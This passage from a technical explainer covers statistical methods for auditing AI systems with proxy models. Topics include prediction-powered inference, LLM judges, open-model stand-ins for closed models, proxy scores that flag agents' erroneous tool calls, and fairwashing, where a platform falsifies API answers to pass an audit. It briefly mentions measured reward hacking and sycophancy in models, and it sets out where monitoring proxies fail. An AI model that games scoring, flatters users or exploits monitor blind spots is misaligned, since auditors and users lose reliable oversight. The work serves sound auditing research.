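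Setting queries aside for the correction leaves fewer for training the proxy. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use every query for both. The auditor divides the queries into, say, ten parts, trains a proxy on nine of them, measures its average difference from the model's answers on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. No proxy is checked on answers it was trained on. In the paper's comparisons, this method was consistently more precise than setting a fixed share aside.

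### Giving the proxy a weight

A bad proxy can make the difference estimator less precise than counting. When the model's approval rate is 50%, this happens once the proxy disagrees with the model in more than about 25% of cases. When the rate being estimated is 3%, as it might be for a chatbot's toxic replies, it happens once they disagree in more than about 3% of cases.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the proxy a weight λ:

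estimate = average of h\* over the fresh queries + λ · (average of h over the pool − average of h over the fresh queries).

The bracket corrects for an unrepresentative draw. If the fresh queries happen to include more applicants whom the proxy would approve than the pool does, they probably include too many whom the lender would approve as well. A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator and a weight of 0 gives the plain count. With a very large pool, the variance is

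(Var(h\*) − 2λ·Cov(h\*, h) + λ²·Var(h)) / n,

which is smallest at λ = Cov(h\*, h)/Var(h). Substituting that value leaves

(1 − ρ²) · Var(h\*) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the target's answers and the proxy's. When both say yes at the same rate p, the correlation is ρ = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)). The table shows how many fresh queries give the precision of 1,000 queries by counting.

| Rate of yes answers | Disagreement rate | Correlation ρ | Queries with weight 1 | Queries with the best weight |
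|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.90 | 200 | 190 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.60 | 800 | 640 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.40 | 1,200 | 840 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.83 | 340 | 310 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.14 | 1,720 | 980 |

The same 95% fidelity is worth a fivefold saving in the first row and almost nothing in the last.

Proxies for numerical scores can save more queries. GPT-6 Astra's formulas for the stroke models had an average R² of 0.976 on real patients, and the lowest average that Liu and Yang report for any one model is 0.923. Because ρ² is at least as large as R², an auditor estimating a model's average log-odds would need about 42 times fewer queries with an R² of 0.976 and 13 times fewer with an R² of 0.923.

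The best weight depends on the correlation, which the auditor has to estimate from the same few fresh queries. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the intervals Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic say "always improve on classical intervals" do so only with enough data. For n queries with normally distributed answers, the weighted estimate beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 queries and 0.1 for 102. Below that threshold, the error in the estimated weight outweighs the benefit of using the proxy.

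The usual confidence interval hides this harm because it treats the fitted weight as known in advance. On a dataset of protein structures with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. To correct this, they fit the weight on one half of the queries, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the bias, but each weight is fitted on only half the data, so the threshold for normal data rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 queries. An auditor with so few queries and no good reason to trust the proxy should use a simple count without it.

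### How much an imperfect judge can save

Auditors of language models are often limited by human labeling instead, because replies are easy to get but people have to decide whether each one is correct or safe. A second language model can judge the replies, with a few human labels used to correct for its errors. The mathematics is the same, with the human verdict as h\* and the judge's verdict as h.

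*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can save. For yes/no verdicts on randomly drawn inputs, no method that is right on average can have a lower variance than the estimate with the best weight, if it uses only the two sets of verdicts and doesn't model how they depend on the input. The saving is therefore at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), however many verdicts the judge supplies.

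They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a good verdict. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed. For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge rejects every wrong answer but also rejects 10% of all answers by mistake. The judge agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. The correlation is 0.67, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.8.

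The possible saving depends on how many mistakes the judge makes relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many, up to 20. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving. If 97% of a chatbot's replies are safe, a judge that calls every reply safe agrees with people 97% of the time but saves nothing.

The theorem implies that a proxy that is wrong at least as often as a rare behaviour occurs can at best halve the number of queries an audit needs. This limit applies to the last row of the table, where 3% of answers are yes and the proxy is wrong on 5%. It doesn't restrict the lender's auditor, whose proxy is wrong on 5% of applicants, while the lender approves 59% and refuses 41%.

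Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving for language models current in 2024, on a multiple-choice exam and on comparisons between chatbots. With yes/no verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly. Better judges don't necessarily exceed this limit, because the models they evaluate have improved too. An auditor can exceed it when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

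### Recent audits and evaluations

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes the closest recent method to a query-limited audit. The method estimates a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Its proxy is a statistical model of how thousands of earlier language models answered the same questions, which predicts the new model's chance of getting each one right. A regulator that had submitted the same applications to other lenders could do something similar.

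Their method is also more likely to choose questions whose outcome is uncertain. To keep the estimate right on average, it weights each question according to its chance of selection. Berrada and colleagues did much the same, but this method applies the weights to the differences between actual and predicted results. It matched the precision of uniform random sampling with as little as a fifth of the queries.

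The confidence intervals are approximate and rely on many queries. Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple interval with an exact guarantee would be useless, because after 1,200 queries it would extend 1.57 either side of an accuracy that can only lie between 0 and 1. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most other uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation don't allow adaptive choices. An auditor who wants to combine one of these methods with active learning therefore needs a separate random sample for the correction.

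The gains can be small when human judgment is the scarce resource. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots, and the model agreed with people on 68.34%. For a chatbot that wins half its comparisons, ignoring ties, this implies a correlation of about 0.37 between the model's judgments and people's. Even the best weight would save only 13% of the human labels, and a weight of 1 would require 27% more. The researchers therefore train a classifier to pick out the comparisons on which the model is likely to agree with people. *LUCID* (2026) applies the correction to the harder task of labelling whether each step in a language model's reasoning is sound. GPT-5-mini labels every step, and experts label a small subset.

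Fairness audits can also lack outcome data. An auditor checking equal opportunity may know whether the loan was repaid for only a few hundred borrowers. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, study this problem in medicine, where labelling one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes. Within each group, they fit a model that predicts the missing outcomes from the audited model's score and other patient data, then average its predictions over all the unlabelled patients. The fitting procedure makes the prediction errors average to zero for each of the audited model's two possible decisions. The estimate therefore approaches the true value as labels accumulate, even if the prediction model has the wrong form. In two audits, of health records and medical images, this method reduced the variance by about 50%, as much as doubling the number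 of labels would.

### When the correction fails

When a behaviour is rare, an estimate can be right on average but wrong in every audit. Suppose a proxy never reproduces the lender's blank-field fault, which affects one applicant in 1,000. An auditor who sends 200 fresh queries has an 82% chance of seeing no case, which makes both the correction and the estimated rate of the fault zero. In the remaining audits, the estimate is at least 0.5%, five times the true rate. When no case appears, all the differences are zero, so the standard confidence interval has zero width and wrongly implies certainty. The 3/n rule gives a more realistic upper limit of 1.5%.

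A better proxy helps only if it stays accurate on the rare cases. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) measured this with simulated power outages. A simple proxy based on the normal distribution removed less than 0.2% of the variance when outages had a probability of one in 1,000, and none when they were rarer. A proxy trained specifically on simulated outages still worked at one in a million and reduced the runs needed from 380 million to 150 million, but few auditors could send even 150 million queries.

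The correction fails if the target returns false answers, because it relies on those answers being true. Godinot and colleagues make this point about black-box fairness audits in general. If the auditor built the proxy from honest answers and the lender lies on the fresh queries, the correction replaces a roughly right estimate with a wrong one. The smaller sample also makes lying easier. To hide one percentage point of the gap, the lender must falsify ten answers when the auditor queries all 1,000 minority applicants, but only about six when the auditor queries 625.

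## Using an open language model in place of a closed one

BAFA's BERT proxies learned to copy GPT-4.1-mini's scores on one narrow task, but no auditor can train a copy of an entire commercial language model. Many auditors instead study an open model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and treat their findings as evidence about the closed one.

Researchers use an open model in place of a closed one mainly to answer questions that require a model's weights. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, involves reading and altering the network's internal values. A company that sells access to a closed model provides only text and, at best, log-probabilities for a few of the most likely next words. Training a proxy on that text wouldn't reveal the closed model's internal values, because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways.

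Any resemblance between a borrowed open model and the closed target comes from similar training data and methods, because nobody has fitted the open model to the target. The auditor has to measure that resemblance. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, proposed ways to measure it and tried them on eleven models.

### Agreement on answers and on what drives them

Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For each question x, they recorded each model's log-odds of "true" against "false":

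ℓ(x) = ln P(true) − ln P(false).

A value of zero means that the model gives both answers equal probability, and a negative value means that it gives "false" the higher probability. The auditor needs only two log-probabilities, which some closed models' APIs provide.

Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds across all the questions. To compare what drives the answers, Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change:

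attribution = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence).

If removing a sentence lowers the log-odds from 2.2 to 0.4, its attribution is 1.8, so the sentence supported "true". Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' attributions across all 27,516 sentences, including those in the instructions and the questions.

Neither measure can replace the disagreement rate in the bounds on the parity gap, because r² ignores constant differences. A proxy whose log-odds always exceed the target's by 3 has an r² of 1, yet it answers "true" to every question on which the target answers "false" with log-odds between −3 and 0.

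The eleven models were four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llamas (3.1-8B, 3.1-70B, 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers ran the Qwens and the smallest Llama themselves and queried the other six through hosted services. The table gives the median r² on BoolQ.

| Pairs of models and unit removed | Predictions | Attributions |
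|---|---|---|
| All 55 pairs, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All 55 pairs, single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| One local and one hosted model, sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| One local and one hosted model, single words | 0.672 | 0.130 |

Prediction fidelity for individual pairs ranged from 0.097, for a pair that included the smallest Qwen, to 0.956, for the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Models from the same family did not always match more closely than models from different families. Llama 3.3-70B agreed with GPT-4o at 0.852, above the within-family median of 0.710.

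Random variation between runs explains little of the shortfall in attributions, because the highest r² it would allow, estimated from repeated runs, was at least 0.913 for every pair. This variation also doesn't explain the drop at word level, which was just as large among the locally run models, whose results don't vary between runs.

These r² values also determine how many queries a proxy could save. With a weighted estimate that corrects the proxy using fresh queries, the number of queries needed falls by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At an r² of 0.669, an auditor would need about a third as many queries to estimate a hosted model's average log-odds. For the average effect of removing a sentence, an r² of 0.404 reduces the number by a factor of 1.7. For single words, the saving is only 13%.

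The other three benchmarks were WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a blank), ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). Agreement on WinoGrande was much lower, at 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions. Across all benchmarks and settings, predictions agreed more closely than attributions did in 360 of 385 comparisons.

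Agreement was lower still when the researchers changed the instructions instead of removing text. They tried ten alternative sets of instructions on 400 ANLI questions and compared how far each model's log-odds moved. The r² between two models' shifts averaged 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it was 0.095, although the r² between their log-odds was 0.840. An auditor who wants to know how a company's instructions change a closed model's behaviour would therefore learn little by testing those instructions on another model.

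### Agreement on the right answer

Two models can have high prediction fidelity because both are usually right. Suppose the correct answer is "true" for half the questions, and each model's log-odds average +3 on those questions and −3 on the others. The log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5, independently in the two models. The covariance between the models is then 9, and each one's variance is 9 + 1.5² = 11.25. The correlation is 0.8 and r² is 0.64, even though the models share only a tendency to answer correctly.

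Attributions largely escape this effect, because an attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, and whatever the correct answer adds to both cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues checked by computing both measures within subsets of the questions:

| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
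| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Among questions that both models get right, the order reverses, and attributions agree much better than predictions. Part of the reversal comes from the selection, because keeping only questions on which both log-odds have the correct sign narrows their range, which usually lowers a correlation. Even so, the table is evidence against the paper's summary that models which agree on the answer "often disagree on why". When both models are right, one model's confidence is a poor guide to the other's, but they agree fairly well on which sentences matter.

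Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy. Ranking the 55 pairs by prediction fidelity gave almost the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94), and prediction fidelity takes far fewer queries to measure.

Two models can agree merely because both are right, which inflates their measured agreement. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) deals with this by including synthetic texts that have no correct continuation. An auditor of loan decisions could measure agreement separately for strong, weak and borderline applicants. Any two sensible models will approve most of the strong applicants and refuse most of the weak ones, so overall agreement overstates how often they agree on the borderline ones.

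### Attention and other internal signals

Language models combine information from earlier words to predict the next one, and attention weights determine how much each earlier word contributes. Researchers can read these weights in an open model and often use them as a sign of which words matter.

One model's attention is a poor proxy for another's attributions, explaining only 0.2% of their variation, even though the models attended to much the same text. Among the five locally run models, average attention to each sentence agreed with a median r² of 0.904. This similarity extended even to the smallest Qwen, which agreed poorly with every other model on answers.

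One reason is that attention weights are never negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer towards "true" or "false". Attention did somewhat better when direction was ignored, explaining 20% of the variation in the size of the attributions. Part of that is trivial, because the question gets the most attention and has the largest effect when removed. For sentences within the passage, the figure was 12% to 14%, and about 10% after adjustment for sentence length.

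The geometry of the network helps explain the rest. Just before choosing a word, the model represents the whole prompt as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. One direction in that space separates "true" from "false". The attribution of a sentence is

attribution = (distance the point moves) × (alignment with that direction) × (a constant for the model).

A large move at right angles to the direction does not change the answer. The open models agreed well on how far the point moves (0.843) but poorly on how closely the move aligns with the direction (0.201). At word level, agreement on alignment fell to 0.019, which accounts for most of the drop in attribution fidelity.

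Even the agreement on distance is partly an artefact, since removing an instruction moves the point a long way in every model. Within passages the agreement was 0.599, but distance in an open model still explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, far more than attention did. The internals of an open model can therefore suggest how much a sentence matters to a closed one, but not reliably the direction of its effect. An auditor can find the direction more reliably by removing the sentence and querying the closed model again, which doesn't require access to the weights.

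### When Qwen 2.5-14B can stand in for GPT-4o

The r² varies widely between questions, and the auditor can partly predict this variation from the open model alone. Chlenski and colleagues computed how much Qwen 2.5-14B's answer to each question depended on the most important sentence in the passage, which they called the model's support. For the third of questions with the highest support, the most important sentence was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions.

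Picking a sentence at random would have given 29% on the top third, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question gave 63%. The 14-billion-parameter proxy scored 19 points higher than this word-overlap method, which needs no model. The pattern held for all six hosted models, with match rates of 76% to 86% on the top third and 43% to 53% on the rest. Llama 3.1-8B did nearly as well as Qwen.

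Qwen's confidence was not a good substitute for support in predicting whether the sentences would match. On the third of questions where Qwen's log-odds were furthest from zero, the sentences matched the typical hosted model's 57% of the time, compared with 61% on the rest. A model can assign high probability to an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

Qwen answered "true" to more than four fifths of the questions in its top third. When the answer is "true", the passage usually states it in one sentence, but "false" often follows from something the passage leaves out, which removing sentences can't reveal. Removing sentences one at a time also misses facts that the passage repeats, because the model can give the same answer using the sentence that remains.

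For an auditor, the most serious weakness concerns the target's mistakes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models' most important sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even on Qwen's top third, compared with 66% to 80% when both gave the same wrong answer. An open model can therefore help explain an error it shares, but the auditor should first check that it gives the same wrong answer.

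All these results come from tasks with a short list of possible answers. Chlenski and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work, although it is most of what people use language models for. They also had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide log-probabilities, so they could not measure how well an open model matches them.

Even the services that disclose log-probabilities listed only the 19 most likely words. When a model is nearly certain of "true", "false" may not be on the list, so the log-odds are unknown. The researchers left these cases out on BoolQ. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically removed a quarter of the sentences, the ones on which a hosted model was most confident.

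### Flagging an agent's errors

A proxy can be useful without matching the target's answers at all. *Proxy Confidence* tests this on AI agents, language models that act by calling software tools or writing code. Before the action takes effect, an open model reads the same request, the same tool descriptions and the proposed action. It then produces a score from its own log-probabilities, in one of four ways:

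| Score | What the open model computes | Errors it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The probability of "yes" when asked whether the action is correct | Actions that are wrong as a whole |
| Teacher forcing | The probability of the exact values in the agent's call | Wrong values, such as a refund of the wrong amount |
| Request-PMI | How much the user's request raises that probability | Values that the request doesn't support |
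| Tool-choice competition | Whether the chosen tool is likelier than similar ones | Calls to the wrong tool |

Request-PMI is the log-probability of the values given the request minus their log-probability without it. A default such as "currency: US dollars" has a high probability regardless of what the user wants, so that probability alone is not evidence that the default is right.

The Amazon researchers used ROC AUC to measure how well each score ranks correct actions above wrong ones. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the verdict reached 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence reached 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected of a random score.

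That result came from a large open model, not one of the small ones that let the method run with little compute. With a small model, the method beat the agent's stated confidence by an average of only 0.022 across five other datasets. Small models did much better on some tasks, such as scoring calls by three agents from other model families, where request-PMI beat the agents' stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28.

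Access to log-probabilities seems to matter more than model size. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B to state its confidence in an action as a number from 0 to 100, and separately read the probability it gave to "yes". On five of six datasets, the probability's AUC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the stated number's.

Another common check is to run the agent several times and see whether it makes the same call. This works poorly for agents that are nearly always consistent. For two agents that repeated the same call about 95% of the time, agreement among five samples had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the proxy's scores. For more variable agents, the check worked about as well as the proxy.

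The signal fails in several situations:

- When the user had left out information that a call needed, the verdict had an AUC of 0.517, which is close to chance.
- Some agents judged their own actions about as well as the proxy did.
- A high probability sometimes indicated an error, because a routine call was likelier than the unusual one that the request required. The auditor needs some actions already marked right or wrong to find out which way the score points.
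- The proxy can score only actions that the agent takes. In tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, most failures were steps that the agent left out.

Showing the scores to the agent as it worked gave mixed results. On a set of command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, while random numbers in place of the scores gave 44.0%. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the scores raised success from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers raised it to 72.7%. Failed code on AppWorld usually produces an error message, so the agent can already see what went wrong.

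### Why an error detector need not imitate

To flag errors, the proxy has to score wrong actions lower than right ones, but it doesn't have to choose the same actions as the target. A perfect imitation could even be worse than an imperfect one, because it would assign the target's mistakes the same probability as the target did. Judging a program can also be easier than writing one, so a model may recognise a faulty program even if it can't write a correct one.

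An earlier version of the idea relied on the fact that questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, had GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the same multiple-choice questions, then used Llama 2's confidence in its own answers to estimate whether GPT-4's were correct. They ranked the questions by confidence and measured GPT-4's accuracy on the top-ranked ones, averaged over cutoffs from a few questions to all of them. Ranking by Llama 2's confidence gave 82.1%, compared with 80.5% for GPT-4's stated confidence and 73.5% for a random order. Combining the two models' confidence gave 83.4%.

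Even the confidence of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which averaged 47.2% accuracy, worked about as well as the stated confidence of much stronger models, or better. One reason is that GPT-4 stated the same confidence, 0.9, for half of the questions, so its stated confidence couldn't separate good answers from bad ones within that half. However, when Llama is confident in one answer and GPT-4 gives another, the method counts Llama's confidence in favour of GPT-4's answer.

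An auditor can use such scores to decide what to review. In one test of *Proxy Confidence*, each sequence of calls contained one planted error, and only one call could be reviewed. Choosing that call by its score led to a repair in 92% of cases, compared with 42% when it was chosen at random. But the error rate among calls chosen this way would overstate the agent's overall rate, so estimating the overall rate requires the kind of weighted selection that Berrada and colleagues used.

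### Predicting one model's behaviour with another

An auditor who wants to predict what a closed model would do, rather than judge whether it was right, could train another language model on its answers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Looking Inward*, a study of whether models know things about themselves that outsiders don't. They asked about simple properties of a model's answer to a given prompt, such as its second character or whether it would favour short-term or long-term gain.

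Models were poor at predicting even their own answers. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on new datasets. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's accuracy in predicting its own behaviour was 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Training a model to predict itself or another model did not work well for properties of long outputs, such as stories.

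Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to facts about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation from later work: models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. Binder's critics found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this effect of similarity. If they are right, an auditor should look for a proxy that resembles the target in design and behaviour, rather than simply the most capable one.

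On other tasks, a proxy's capability can matter more than its resemblance to the target. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained models to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change a model's answer. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. The effect of an edit probably depends more on the content of the prompt than the second character of an answer does, so a model that understands the prompt better has a greater advantage.

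A proxy that always predicts "no change" can score well when edits rarely change the output, so Zeng and colleagues count only the improvement over the best constant guess.

Measuring how similar models behave may be better than asking any model for a prediction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine tests of behaviour and twelve model configurations. In the sycophancy test, for example, they recorded how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each exam subject. They then checked whether the other models' average rates predicted the subjects where the target did this most often.

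The correlation averaged 0.53 across all the tests. When the researchers showed the target the exact questions and asked it to predict its own rates, the correlation was 0.24. Claude Sonnet 4, given a record of the target's behaviour under other conditions, reached 0.28.

The correlations behind this average vary widely. The correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 0.83 for exam performance and 0.67 for sycophancy. It was only 0.31 for demographic bias, the subject of the lender's audit, and −0.09 for one test of whether agents follow company policy. These correlations also don't measure the overall level of a behavior, so other models could show correctly where the target is most biased while being half as biased themselves.

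Blandfort and Pawar suggest using a similar model's measured behaviour when nobody can test the target directly. The auditor then can't check how closely the two models match, but can at least test how well the available models predict one another. If a behaviour is common in different situations for different models, there is little reason to expect their average to match the target.

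## Checking a system's official answers against a second source

A regulator that audits the lender through a special interface can use the public website as a proxy to check whether ordinary customers get the same answers. The answers should match closely because the same company runs both systems.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, worked out how much protection such a comparison gives. They considered online platforms, which increasingly have to offer regulators an API. Using the API reveals who is asking, so the regulator also collects data as an ordinary user would, usually by scraping public pages with bots. The proxy in their paper is the rule for working out, from the public data, what the API's answers should be.

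### Poor, intermediate and perfect proxies

Formally, the rule assigns a probability to a set of API answers A, given public data B:

φ(A, B) = P(A | B).

The regulator chooses a cutoff ζ and calls the two sources consistent if φ(A, B) is at least ζ. The proxy's grade depends on how many sets of API answers are consistent with the public data.

| Grade | API answers consistent with the public data | Example for the lender |
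|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Exactly one set | The website gives a final decision on any application |
| Intermediate | Several sets, but not all | The website gives a provisional decision, which the lender sometimes reverses |
| Poor | Every set | The website only advertises loans |

An API is verifiable if the regulator has a perfect proxy and can check every API answer with some public data. An API is necessary if the regulator cannot estimate the audited property accurately without it.

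With a perfect proxy, any false answer differs from the only consistent one, so the regulator can expose it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such an API is also dispensable:

1. Take the audit that the regulator would run on an honest API. It consists of some queries, their answers, and a calculation that turns the answers into a verdict with a known error.
2. For each of those answers, the regulator can collect public data with which only that answer is consistent.
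3. Applying the rule to these data gives the regulator exactly the answers that the honest API would have given.
4. The same calculation on the same answers gives the same verdict, with the same error and the same confidence.

The regulator does not use the API in steps 2 to 4, so it does not need the API. Therefore, a regulator that needs an API cannot fully check it.

With a poor proxy, the regulator cannot check anything. Suppose the platform knows the queries and the test. If its honest answers pass, it returns them. If they fail, it returns false answers that pass, and no public data can contradict them because every set of answers is consistent with that data. The only exception is a test that no answers can pass, but that test would fail every platform and make the audit pointless.

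The regulator cannot rely on the public data alone either. If those data gave an accurate verdict, the regulator could reject any API answers that led to the opposite verdict. That rule would work better than a poor proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator has nothing better.

With an intermediate proxy, the API can be neither verifiable nor necessary. Suppose the public data are consistent with two possible sets of API answers, and both put the lender over the legal limit. The regulator can't tell which set is true, so the API isn't verifiable, but it isn't necessary either because both sets give the same verdict. The remaining uncertainty can't change the verdict, just as the proxy's error can't when the lender's distance from the limit is larger than that error.

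The API is dispensable as a source of information, but it may still save the regulator a lot of work if the regulator can trust its answers after a few spot checks. The number of checks needed depends on how much disparity the false answers hide. In the 400-query audit, two false answers hide one percentage point, and the regulator would have to repeat 311 queries on the website for a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The API would then save little work. Hiding ten points takes 20 false answers, and repeating 55 queries would give the same chance of catching at least one.

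### Pay on a video platform

The first worked example is a simulated video platform with 1,000 creators. The API returns each creator's total views and earnings. The public site shows each video's views, creator and monetization rate (the creator's earnings per view). A creator's earnings should therefore equal the sum of views times rate over all their videos. The simulation pays creators exactly this way, so the sum is a perfect proxy.

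The regulator wants to know whether more popular creators earn more. The parity score is the probability that the less popular of two creators also earns less, and the platform complies if the score is above 0.8. The platform pays a random third of the creators 10 cents per view and the rest 1 cent. Its score is 0.776, so it does not comply.

A short calculation reproduces this score and shows how to cheat. Let q be the share of creators with the high rate. Two random creators have different rates with probability 2q(1 − q). In about half of those pairs, the creator with the high rate is the less popular one but earns more anyway. Ignoring the few pairs in which one creator has more than ten times the other's views,

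score ≈ 1 − q(1 − q).

For q = 1/3, that is 0.78. The platform can raise the score by making the API report earnings that imply a different q:

| What the API reports | Creators with false earnings | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings | 0 | 0.78 |
| Low-rate earnings for some high-rate creators | 57 | 0.80 |
| High-rate earnings for some low-rate creators | 167 | 0.75 |
| High-rate earnings for more of the low-rate creators | 391 | 0.80 |

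In the simulation, the platform passed after falsifying the earnings of 20% of the high-rate creators, or about 67 people. Raising the reported earnings of low-rate creators backfires at first, because it brings the two groups closer to equal size. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tried swapping the reported earnings of creators next to each other in the popularity ranking, and each round of swaps raised the score. The score calculated from the public data stayed at 0.776 throughout.

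### Dividing 200 queries between auditing and checking

A regulator with a limited budget has to divide it between estimating the score and checking for false answers. It can query the API about a creator and use the answer for the estimate, or it can query the API and also look up that creator's videos, which uses more of the budget but can expose a false answer. In the simulation, the regulator had about 200 queries, and the platform had falsified 20% of the high-rate creators' earnings. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that using 46% of the budget for estimation gave a 10% margin of error and a 0.96 probability of finding at least one inconsistency.

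The budget corresponds to 0.25% of all creators and videos, so there are about 80,000 creators and videos in total, with 79 videos per creator. The regulator uses 92 queries for estimation and gets one or two more API answers from the checks. With about 93 answers, the margin of error is 1.96·√(0.25/93), or about 0.10.

The detection rate is harder to reproduce. Looking up all of a creator's videos takes 80 queries, including the one to the API, so the remaining 108 queries cover little more than one complete check. Only 6.7% of creators have false earnings, so the chance of finding one is about 9%. The regulator can stop checking a creator early if the videos it has seen already account for more money than the API reported. For a falsified creator this takes about eight videos on average, but even then 108 queries cover only 12 creators, and the chance of finding a falsified one is about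 56%.

The regulator would do better with a check that takes only two queries per creator. It can divide a creator's reported earnings by their reported views to get a rate per view, then compare that with the rate shown on a single video. This lets the regulator check 54 creators, which gives it a 98% chance of finding a false answer. The check works only because each creator has one rate for all their videos. If rates varied, the regulator would have to look up more videos per creator.

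The split is better for catching the lie than for auditing pay. The true score is only 2.4 points below the limit, so an estimate with a margin of ten points can't show whether the platform complies, even if every answer is honest. By the same formula, a margin of 2.4 points would require about 1,670 creators, more than the platform has.

### Sex guessed from first names

The second example has an intermediate proxy. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a logistic regression on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They audited it with the disparate impact ratio, here the rate of high-income predictions for women divided by the rate for men. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a violation.

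The API receives each person's true sex. The public service receives a first name and guesses the person's sex, mainly from the name's last letter. The researchers gave everyone in the dataset a random name from the 25 most common for their sex in Pennsylvania in 1990. The guess was right for 69.1% of people. The regulator guesses the same way, so it puts nearly a third of people in the wrong group.

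The ratio was 0.252 through the API and 0.360 through the public service, a relative error of 43%. Both are far below the threshold of 0.8, so the verdict is the same. If the true ratio were 0.7, the same relative error would raise the measured ratio to 0.7 × 1.43 = 1.0, and the regulator would clear a model that breaks the rule. With an error of this size, the regulator detects a violation only if the true ratio is below 0.8/1.43, or 0.56.

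The relative error would be below 43%, because wrong guesses pull the ratio towards 1, and a ratio already close to 1 has less room to move. But the verdict would still flip. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and the model predicts a high income for 20% of men and 14% of women, a ratio of 0.7. If 30.9% of each sex end up in the wrong group, the measured rates are 18.1% and 15.9%, a ratio of 0.87, which is well above the limit.

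The same calculation turns a true ratio of 0.252 into 0.63, much higher than the 0.360 the researchers measured. The measured ratio is lower partly because the public service itself uses the guessed sex. Someone whose name suggests a woman gets the model's prediction for women, whatever their actual sex, and this widens the gap between the guessed groups. The 0.360 therefore combines the regulator's sorting errors with a real difference between the two channels. Neither number is the ratio between actual women and men who use the public service, which is presumably what a regulator would care about most.

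### When the second source can mislead

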